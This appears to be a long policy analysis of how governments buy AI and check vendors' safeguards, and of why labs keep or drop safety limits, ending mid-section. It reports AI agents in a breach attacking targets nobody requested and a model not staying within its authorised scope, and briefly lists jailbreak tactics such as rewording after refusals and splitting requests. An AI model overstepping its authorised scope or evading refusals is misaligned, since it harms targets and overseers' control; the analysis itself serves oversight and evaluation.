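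The two buyers might disagree if the supplier went further and trained the model to put equal numbers of men and women on every shortlist. A US official could reasonably call that an ideological judgement. But the EU clauses don't demand equal shortlists, so the supplier could leave this out, or offer it as a setting that the customer has to turn on. The politics on the two sides conflict more than the texts do. A supplier that changed its model for a European government might still have to disclose the change to GSA, and some companies may prefer to make a separate American version rather than explain the change.

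Separate contracts are usually enough when the terms concern data or permission rather than the model's behaviour. GSA requires vendors to keep federal data apart from other customers' data, while the EU clauses let the buyer demand that the supplier destroy its data and prove it. A developer can meet both requirements by storing the buyer's data separately, and can still offer all its customers the same model.

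In principle, a developer could satisfy both California's proposed certification and the Pentagon's any-lawful-use term. It could tell California that it has safeguards against unlawful surveillance and also let the Pentagon use its model for all lawful purposes, because both commitments depend on what the law allows. They could conflict over surveillance that is legal but that Californian officials would consider an abuse, such as tracking people through location data that an agency has bought.

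How much the developer had to disclose would then depend on how California worded the form. If officials asked only about the product sold to the state, the developer could describe its ordinary usage policy and keep different terms for the Pentagon. If they asked about the company's policies for every customer, it would have to disclose the exception. The order refers to companies' "policies and safeguards" and "the misuse of their technologies", which suggests the broader question, but officials could choose either.

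A vendor can also lose a large government customer over its limits on use and find another that accepts them. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's term, and four months after the resulting ban, California announced that its agencies could buy Claude at a discount.

Companies that use Claude in their own work have less freedom. An engineering firm might maintain traffic software for California and logistics software for the Pentagon. California would let the firm use Claude for the first job, but the Pentagon could tell it to remove Claude from the second. California's guidance cannot protect the firm's Pentagon contract, so the firm may well use only tools the Pentagon accepts, even for its other customers.

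### Paperwork or products?

There is no good evidence that the European or Californian purchasing rules have changed a frontier developer's model. The EU clauses are optional, and a developer that dislikes them can sell to public bodies that use their own contracts. California's rules have added paperwork by requiring bidders to disclose their use of AI, but bidders can make this disclosure without changing their products.

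Labels on AI-generated material are the most likely exception, because a vendor has to build them. But it is hard to give California's purchasing rules much credit for these labels, because the Special Provisions refer vendors to the California AI Transparency Act, which regulates them whether or not a company sells to the state. A developer that added a watermark in 2026 could have been responding to the purchasing rules, the Act, or similar laws elsewhere.

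The clearest product changes for a government customer were for US federal agencies. Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security agencies and dealt with the refusals that had frustrated researchers at the CDC. In both cases, an agency had a specific problem with the model and could tell whether Anthropic had fixed it. A general request to explain a policy on bias gives a developer's engineers much less to work on.

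California now seems to be relying more on regulation. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. They regulate who may audit AI systems but do not make an audit a condition of doing business in the state. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the November panel went further and recommended state safety and security standards and mandatory independent tests of AI models. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December. Unlike a purchasing rule, a law based on these recommendations could also cover a developer that never sells to the state.

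## How can a buyer check that a safeguard works?

Claude's refusals of prompts from the CDC were easy to notice, but most safeguards are harder to check because they guard against something that rarely happens. A city might use a coding assistant for a year without anyone asking it for malware, so the city wouldn't learn whether the assistant would have refused.

If a buyer is unlikely to notice a missing safeguard, a vendor has a reason to leave it out. Suppose a safeguard costs the vendor 10, and the contract lets the buyer claim 50 if it is missing. If the buyer has a 10% chance of finding out, leaving out the safeguard costs the vendor 5 on average. Honest vendors then have to charge more than dishonest ones, and a buyer who cannot tell them apart will tend to choose the cheaper offer. Complying becomes cheaper only when the chance of discovery is above 20%. A written requirement therefore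 sets a standard only if the buyer has a fair chance of discovering that a safeguard is missing.

The table lists the main ways to check, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | After the vendor updates the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's statement | What the vendor will promise in writing | Whether the promise is true | The promise may still apply, but nobody has checked the new version |
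| Standard questionnaire | How several vendors answer the same questions | Whatever a vendor leaves out or doesn't know | Out of date until the vendor answers again |
| Certificate | That an assessor found certain processes or security controls in place | How the model behaves | Usually still valid, even if the model refuses less |
| Buyer's own tests | How often one version fails on the buyer's tasks | Rare failures and skilled attacks | The buyer has to test again |
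| Independent evaluation | How well one version withstands specialists | The buyer's own settings and tasks | The evaluators need access to the new version |
| Monitoring in use | Failures in real work, whatever the version | Failures that nobody recognises | Monitoring continues and may reveal the change |

### Statements and questionnaires

A signed statement gives the buyer something to enforce if it proves false, but doesn't help the buyer check whether it is true. A questionnaire at least makes all vendors answer the same questions. Many American local governments use the AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open-ended questions from the GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 public bodies as members.

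In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined how well the FactSheet works. They interviewed nine people at vendors and ten at public agencies, and collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers separately on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, then settled their differences by discussion.

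Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on this. But 22 got the lowest score on training data, and 21 contained no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a way to measure performance. Some vendors gave figures, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but none had used a public data set that a buyer could also have used to test a rival's product.

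The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treated them partly as advertising and worried that competitors would read them. Many vendors also build on another company's model and don't know what data went into it, a problem that making the questionnaire compulsory would not solve.

The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true. The vendors interviewed all had 200 employees or fewer, so the study is weak evidence of how a frontier developer would answer. Kuehnert and colleagues partnered with the coalition's leaders but advised them not to base a quality certificate on FactSheets alone. The researchers think the form works better as the start of a conversation. For example, if a vendor writes that human reviewers control bias, the buyer can ask who the reviewers are and what they look for.

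*AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) describes assessments that government agencies in Brazil, Singapore and Canada must complete before acquiring certain AI tools, and warns that such procedures can be done for show and have little effect.

### Certificates

Kuehnert and colleagues write that agencies often use security and management certificates as a shortcut, but that no comparable certificate exists for a model's behaviour or bias. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. A company could pass this audit even if its model writes malware on request.

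FedRAMP's security assessment also does not evaluate what the model writes, though it helps protect officials' prompts from theft.

### The buyer's own tests

US agencies can use USAi, a GSA platform, to try models before buying them. FedTech (2025) described it as a free service for comparing models from developers including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Bordoloi (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. GSA's new clause also gives the government the right to test models it has already bought.

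An agency can test a safeguard on its own documents and tasks, which it knows better than any outside evaluator, but it needs people who can design the tests. *Six Ways Federal Agencies Keep Getting AI Procurement Wrong*, a summary of a GAO report from April 2026, notes that every agency GAO studied had difficulty getting access to AI experts. States and cities are probably worse off. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that the standard purchasing process in states and cities covers cost and vendors' qualifications, but these governments typically lack the capacity to assess an algorithm's risks.

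A pilot is a simpler test, and the Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a non-profit that works on public purchasing, encourages buyers to run one. However, Gisele Waters, who led the work on a purchasing standard for AI, warned on a podcast by NASPO (2025), the association of US state procurement officials, that free pilots can be dangerous. Once staff have built their work around a product, the agency may find it hard to stop using it, even if it never formally chose the product.

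### Government institutes

Two government bodies have expertise that most buyers lack. Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether leading models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and tries to break the models' safeguards. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and measures the capabilities and security of leading models. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

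FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one of the American centre's newer tests. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, worked with the centre on 600 chemistry questions that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, and tried them on about 30 models. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Some of those answers may have been appropriate, since many chemists have good reasons to ask. But Scale also found that models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

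Other NIST tests have little to do with safeguards. A programme that began in July 2026 compares models' performance in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

No public rule in either country seems to make a purchase depend on an institute's results. The closest link is an agreement between the American centre and GSA. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the agreement will provide guidelines for assessing models before use and tools for measuring them afterwards. MeriTalk adds that the centre will choose benchmarks, interpret them and do hands-on testing. Neither source describes a pass mark, so an agency could apparently buy a model that did badly or that the centre never tested.

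Buyers could still use the results informally if they could see them. But in 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found that the American centre had stopped publishing its research and lacked a permanent leader. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of the British institute's. Officials had also recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which made critics worry that the government might alter or suppress findings.

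A buyer who cannot read government institutes' findings on AI safety must rely almost entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors the companies choose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that all AI safety claims rest on such tests, but this overlooks the institutes' work.

### Monitoring in use

Some failures appear only after a purchase. Waters' colleague Cari Miller told NASPO about a local government that attached an AI system to its rubbish trucks to find potholes. The system also began reporting homeless camps. A test of how well it found potholes would not have revealed this.

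Monitoring works best for failures that staff can see, such as wrong answers or needless refusals. It is much less useful for checking whether a model would refuse to write malware. If no employee has asked it to, a buyer can't tell from a year of clean records how the model would respond.

### Purchases that skip the checks

These methods help only if a purchase reaches someone who would use them. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) found in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* that purchases often did not. They interviewed 19 employees who dealt with technology or purchasing in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024.

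In some of these cities, employees could buy an inexpensive tool with a city purchasing card, or start using a free one, without telling anyone. One IT leader said his department often learned of such purchases only afterwards. Even free AI tools can be risky. An employee in his city used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the vendor. Yet cities exempt small purchases from review because they assume that expensive ones are riskier. Cities also "piggyback" on another government's contract, often without negotiating any terms themselves.

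Even a formal purchase could leave buyers little chance to test the product. Cities had to sign a contract before they could use a product behind a paywall, and several employees regretted the terms after harms appeared. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor.

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which could also cover free and cheap tools. One built its review into the online system for all its purchases, so staff were fairly confident of catching any AI. The researchers found their small sample through their contacts, and it leaned towards large cities. Employees of smaller cities tended to feel less prepared, so the typical American city may do worse. Three of the researchers also worked on the FactSheet study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

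### The steps in IEEE 3119

A city that does run a formal purchase can follow IEEE 3119-2025, a standard written for AI. IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, published it in May of that year. The standard divides a purchase into six processes, illustrated here with a city that wants a coding assistant.

1. **Problem definition.** The city works out what it needs, such as help updating old software, and whether AI is a sensible answer.
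2. **Solicitation preparation.** It writes requirements specific to AI before inviting offers. These might include refusing to write malware and giving notice of new model versions.
3. **Vendor evaluation.** It judges the company, where questionnaires and certificates are useful.
4. **Solution evaluation.** It judges the product, which is the time to test it.
5. **Contract negotiation.** It agrees the pass mark, the right to retest and what happens if the model fails.
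6. **Contract monitoring.** It watches the system in use and repeats the test when the model changes.

Separating the vendor from the product is especially useful for AI because a well-run company can still sell a model that fails. IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* singles out the second process as significant because it introduces AI-specific requirements early in the purchase. The standard comes with more than 26 tools, including IEEE's risk registers and scoring guides for vendors. It covers only commercial products bought under a formal contract, so it excludes free tools and many purchases by card.

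### A test for malware requests

Suppose the city's requirement is "the model refuses requests for malware". Before testing, the city has to define malware, perhaps as code intended to damage, spy on or take over a system without its owner's permission. It also has to define a failure, which should include any answer that contains working malware, even if the model adds a warning. The test should use the same model version, filters and settings that the city's staff will use.

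Security staff then write 2,000 varied requests, on topics such as ransomware and password stealers, and keep them secret. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which means they can do well on familiar questions without doing well on new ones. The staff pick 300 requests at random and submit each in a fresh conversation. The safeguard passes only if it has no failures.

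The number 300 comes from a short calculation. If a model fails on 1% of such requests, its chance of refusing *n* of them in a row is 0.99ⁿ. The city wants that chance to be at most 5%, so that it has at least a 95% chance of catching the model:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 trials, or 300 for convenience. Rarer failures need far more.

| Failure rate the city wants to detect | Trials needed without a failure |
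|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the test finds no failures, a failure rate of 1% or more is unlikely, but the true rate could be anywhere below that. At a rate of 0.5%, a model would fulfil about 50 of 10,000 malware requests.

If the city allows no failures, it can also reject a good model. A model that fails only once in 1,000 requests has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. The city could instead run 473 trials and allow one failure. That gives the same protection against a 1% failure rate and cuts the better model's chance of being rejected to about 8%.

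The city needs a second test, because a model that refused everything would pass the first. The city could submit 300 legitimate requests, such as asking how to remove a known virus, and allow no more than six refusals.

The results apply only to the version tested. After an update, the city should draw 300 unused requests and separately repeat any that an earlier version failed. If the vendor updates the model every month, the original 2,000 will last only six tests, so staff will have to keep writing more. Under the zero-failure rule, the model that fails once in 1,000 requests would have a 97% chance of failing at least one of twelve monthly tests. A sensible contract would call for a larger second test after a failure, rather than immediate termination.

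### Random trials and determined attackers

The 300 trials measure how often the model fails on requests like those the staff wrote. If one wording in 100,000 gets past the safeguards, the city's test has about a 0.3% chance of including one. An attacker can look for a request that works by changing the wording after each refusal, splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces, or copying a prompt that someone else has published. Once an attacker finds a request that works, it may work almost every time.

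Persistence alone also helps an attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Account bans can make repeated attempts harder, which is another reason to test the whole service and not only the model.

To test the safeguard against determined attackers, the city could pay two specialists to spend 40 hours each trying to get working malware from the model, and record how long the first success takes. The result would show roughly how much effort an attack requires, though it would depend on the specialists' skill and would not give a failure rate. Repeating the test for every update would be expensive, so the city might do it only for major new versions. Cities that already share contracts could split the cost if they use the same model with the same settings.

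## Why is it costly for one lab to keep a safeguard that its rivals lack?

Even a safeguard that passes every test has drawbacks for its developer. If all the leading labs have it, they face similar drawbacks and none falls behind, but if only one has it, its rivals can charge less, release sooner or accept a customer that the lab turned away. Good evidence supports some of these drawbacks, while the case for others rests mostly on argument.

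### What a safeguard costs

Computing power is the easiest cost to measure. In August 2026 OpenAI strengthened its monitoring of models during development, which added about 20% to the computing power needed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A rival without the monitoring could use that extra computing power to build a better model. OpenAI was also devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

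Safeguards also take time. OpenAI announced its training pause that month in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying staff were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until their training runs met the new requirements. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No published figure shows how many sales OpenAI lost to these delays.

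Testing takes up staff time too. In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring a full round of tests after every six months of improvements to a model instead of every three. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the old schedule had forced teams to keep running tests when they could have been designing better ones. Anthropic also acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

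The clearest example of a lost sale is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. On the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI signed a deal allowing the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. But Anthropic's losses came partly from government retaliation, which a lab would not normally face for turning down a customer.

A safeguard that makes a model refuse more requests makes it less useful, and frustrated customers can often switch easily to a rival's model. There is no good public evidence of how many customers labs lose this way.

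Investors could also lose patience with a lab that slows down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public and that xAI has raised $20 billion in a single funding round. Investors who pay for growth may well object to delays, but no major lab is publicly known to have lost an investor because it kept a safeguard. Researchers might also leave a lab where safety rules delay their work, but the limited evidence about staff suggests that safeguards help a lab recruit.

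### A game with two labs

An invented example shows why two labs might both drop a limit they would both prefer to keep. A government offers a contract worth 200. Lab A's and Lab B's usage policies both forbid one lawful use of their models, and the government would rather buy a model without that limit.

If both labs keep the limit, the government accepts it half the time and splits the contract between them, so each lab can expect 50 (half of 200, half the time). Each also values the shared norm at 60, perhaps because it thinks the forbidden use is dangerous, which brings its total to 110. If only one lab drops the limit, it wins the whole contract, worth 200, and the norm is gone. If both drop it, they split the contract and get 100 each.

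| | Lab B keeps the limit | Lab B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A keeps the limit** | A gets 110, B gets 110 | A gets 0, B gets 200 |
| **Lab A drops the limit** | A gets 200, B gets 0 | A gets 100, B gets 100 |

Suppose Lab B keeps the limit. Lab A then gets 110 by keeping it too and 200 by dropping it. If B drops the limit, A gets nothing by keeping it and 100 by dropping it. A therefore does better by dropping the limit whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. Both labs drop it and get 100 each, although they could have had 110 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

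Even if the government always accepted the limit when both labs kept it, each lab would still have a reason to drop it. A lab would get 160 if both kept the limit (100 from the contract and 60 from the norm), but 200 if it were the only one to drop it.

The result changes if the labs care more about the norm. If its rival keeps the limit, a lab that also keeps it gets 50 plus whatever the norm is worth to it, so it does better by keeping the limit once the norm is worth more than 150. But if the rival drops the limit, the lab still does better by dropping it too. It would therefore be stable for both labs to keep the limit or for both to drop it.

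Each lab's choice then depends on how sure it is that the other will keep the limit. If the norm is worth 160, a lab should keep the limit only if it is more than about 91% sure. If the norm is worth 300, it needs to be only 40% sure. Labs that care a lot about a norm can therefore maintain it with much weaker evidence that the other will do the same.

Repeated contracts can also help sustain the norm. Suppose the norm is worth 60 again, but the same contract comes up every year. Once one lab drops the limit, the other drops it for good. The first lab gains 90 in the year it breaks the norm and then loses 10 in every later year, so it would take nine more contracts to cancel out the gain. A lab that expects the market to look completely different in three years has little reason to give much weight to losses spread over nine.

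A lab might also value keeping its limit even when its rival has dropped a similar one. If the lab values this at more than 100, it will keep the limit in every case. Anthropic behaved this way when it refused the Pentagon's term.

Unlike the labs in this game, real labs can keep part of a norm. OpenAI, for example, accepted the Pentagon's general term but negotiated some limits of its own. There are also more than two labs, which makes a norm harder to maintain because a buyer needs only one to give way. And the game covers only limits that the buyer dislikes. Many buyers would welcome other safeguards, such as better protection against theft of their data.

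### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Some labs' safety frameworks include provisions for how rivals behave. In April 2025 OpenAI added one for when another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It said it "may adjust" its own requirements in response, but only under four conditions. It must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

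The argument rests on marginal risk, the risk that one model adds beyond that of models already available. If a rival has released a model that will explain how to make a pathogen, a criminal refused by ChatGPT can use that model instead. OpenAI's filter then still annoys legitimate biologists but prevents much less harm than before.

This reasoning works best for misuse and does not apply when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. If OpenAI's agents might break into another company's systems, as they did at Hugging Face, a rival's careless release does not make those agents safer. Even for misuse, a second unprotected model can add risk if it is cheaper, more capable or easier to use than the first.

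OpenAI's conditions should prevent it from loosening its rules quietly, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. It does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause, though an outsider might struggle to notice a change because the original requirements are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

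The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a broader objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He noted that other labs shared several of the faults he found in OpenAI's framework, but added that "Reality does not grade on a curve". A lab can be more careful than all its rivals and still not be careful enough. He was discussing the whole framework, but his point is a good reply to any clause of this kind. OpenAI may change the clause when it finishes rewriting the framework.

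### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic went further and reorganised its whole policy around what rivals do. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

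Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also makes three promises that depend on its competitors, and the first two concern models that could automate AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will Anthropic delay a model? |
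|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| One competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

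The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic has promised only to "strongly consider" pausing in cases like that. The second promise doesn't bind Anthropic if even one competitor is careless.

Anthropic argues mainly that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If it paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It admits that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

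Williams and Freund describe a second reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to decide that a model had crossed a threshold, because that decision could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause. The new policy requires regular risk reports and has fewer automatic consequences when the news is bad. That could lead Anthropic to report more honestly, though readers still have to trust its account of its own models.

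Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it was binding itself "to the mast".

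A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was not persuaded, arguing that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on its rivals, it could have said so directly. The commenter therefore called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

Karnofsky is right that even the 2023 version had an exception for an "extreme emergency" involving reckless rivals. But the commenter is right about how a reasonable reader would have understood the promise, because the exception was for rare cases, while the new policy treats reckless rivals as a normal part of planning. Anyone who had relied on the promise, such as an employee who joined because of it, lost a commitment that mattered to them.

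In return, Anthropic has taken on a new duty to disclose. If it justifies going ahead partly because rivals' models are already dangerous, it must publish how its protections compare with theirs and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when its own models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the industry's total risk. A lab that made no promises about its rivals would not have to disclose any of this.

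### What counts as comparable

These clauses work only if a lab can tell how good its rivals' safeguards are. Anthropic needs "strong evidence" before its second and third promises apply, but a rival may keep its best protections secret. If one lab relaxes its rules because it wrongly concludes that another has become careless, a third may see this and do the same.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about thresholds. Because companies define them differently, a company can claim to be as careful as its rivals while having much weaker rules. Stricter companies then face pressure to relax theirs. The paper quotes Google DeepMind's admission that its framework protects society only if other organisations "provide similar levels of protection".

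They propose a common measure for misuse, which is the harm that a model can be expected to add each year. For one kind of attack, the calculation is:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm from each success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at an attack that does $1 million of damage when it works. If a publicly available model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%, it adds $20 million to the expected harm each year, raising it from $10 million to $30 million. If releasing the model only to vetted users would cut criminals' access to a fifth, the model would add $4 million instead. Labs could use this calculation to compare a weak model that anyone can use with a strong one that few people can.

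The numbers in this example are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues describe the values in their estimates for cyberattacks as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a minimum standard for biological weapons. They conclude that OpenAI's "High" threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks describe roughly the same harm. A common minimum for cyberattacks therefore looks achievable, although Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

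### Safeguards that pay

Amodei has long argued that safeguards can also help a company compete. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says the same sometimes happens with customers.

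This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. But Amodei names no company, practice or customer, and he has an obvious interest in people believing the story. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in there. If so, other companies might overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits.

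Mowshowitz also doubts that the strategy is good for safety overall. Amodei admits that a lab has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If the safeguards that labs copy from each other are still inadequate, Mowshowitz thinks they don't justify the extra speed.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission, but its revenue run rate still grew about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, while it was fighting the Pentagon over its limits. A lab can evidently keep an unpopular limit and still grow very fast. Customers may have chosen Claude because they thought it was the best model for their work, rather than for its safeguards.

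A lab can also lose money and time by going without a safeguard. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court has yet to test these claims, but a lawsuit of this size is expensive in itself. OpenAI had already lost two weeks of one kind of training in the months after the breach. Such losses fall mainly on the lab that lacked the safeguard, so they give it a reason to act even if its rivals do nothing.

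### The pledge that OpenAI matched

The best example of one lab matching another's promise began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face breach had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6–12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

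Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading lab gives a team of outsiders continuing, "employee-like" access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

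Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step, letting in outside evaluators. This fits the two-lab game well, because a lab that hosts evaluators gives up some office space, staff time and secrecy, while a lab that slows down alone may lose its lead. Evaluators can also make later agreements easier by helping each lab check whether its rivals are keeping their word.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. He agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-level access. Anthropic's example clearly affected the timing and wording of Altman's promise, though it may not have been the only cause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman saying that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right"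 but did not commit xAI to anything specific.

On 15 September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security. His example suggests that a lab can hold back a model without an agreement, at least when it sees a problem in that model. Later that month, Meta joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. This is a weaker commitment than giving outside researchers employee-level access, as Anthropic did.

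Anthropic carried out its pledge in October, and OpenAI began its own programme on 16 November. The table draws on Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), ITPro, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
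| Evaluators | Six people from METR | Apollo Research (six people), Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A defined topic for each group, such as whether models try to undermine their developers' controls |
| Length | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo Research |
| Tools and data | Company laptops and internal tools on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the topic |
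| Talking to staff | Much as with a colleague, except about customers' data, legal advice and model architecture | For Apollo Research, approved employees; it must inform OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic, which can redact narrow categories; METR can say whether it agrees with the redactions | Public reports; Apollo Research can also explain the limits on its work |

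OpenAI has brought in more organisations than Anthropic, but has given them narrower access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews were important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. For example, an evaluator who studies only the records OpenAI provides might never hear that a team had switched off a monitor to meet a deadline.

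OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Apollo Research's right to explain the limits on its work also helps, because readers of its reports will know what it could not check.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme "does not meet Altman's commitment". He noted that OpenAI linked it to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The evidence so far supports his conclusion, though OpenAI calls this a first phase. OpenAI matched what Anthropic said within a day and part of what Anthropic did within about two months, and by then OpenAI also had the accord to honour.

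OpenAI and Anthropic have made less progress on pacing itself. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR did this study separately from its work as an embedded evaluator. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of the study's conclusions matched his own. He also defended Anthropic's heavy redactions, partly on the grounds that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other companies go faster.

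METR was still working on the study when Amodei published his September essay, so the study is poor evidence of whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. In his November essay, he asked for a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. The law would also apply to Anthropic's rivals, so Anthropic could slow down with less fear of losing its lead.

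## What stands in the way of an agreement among labs, and what has been tried?

In the two-lab example, both labs would have done better if both had kept their limit, so they had good reason to promise each other to keep it. Real labs would find such a promise difficult because it may be illegal, each lab would struggle to check whether the others were keeping it, and it would not bind developers who hadn't signed.

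### What competitors may not agree on

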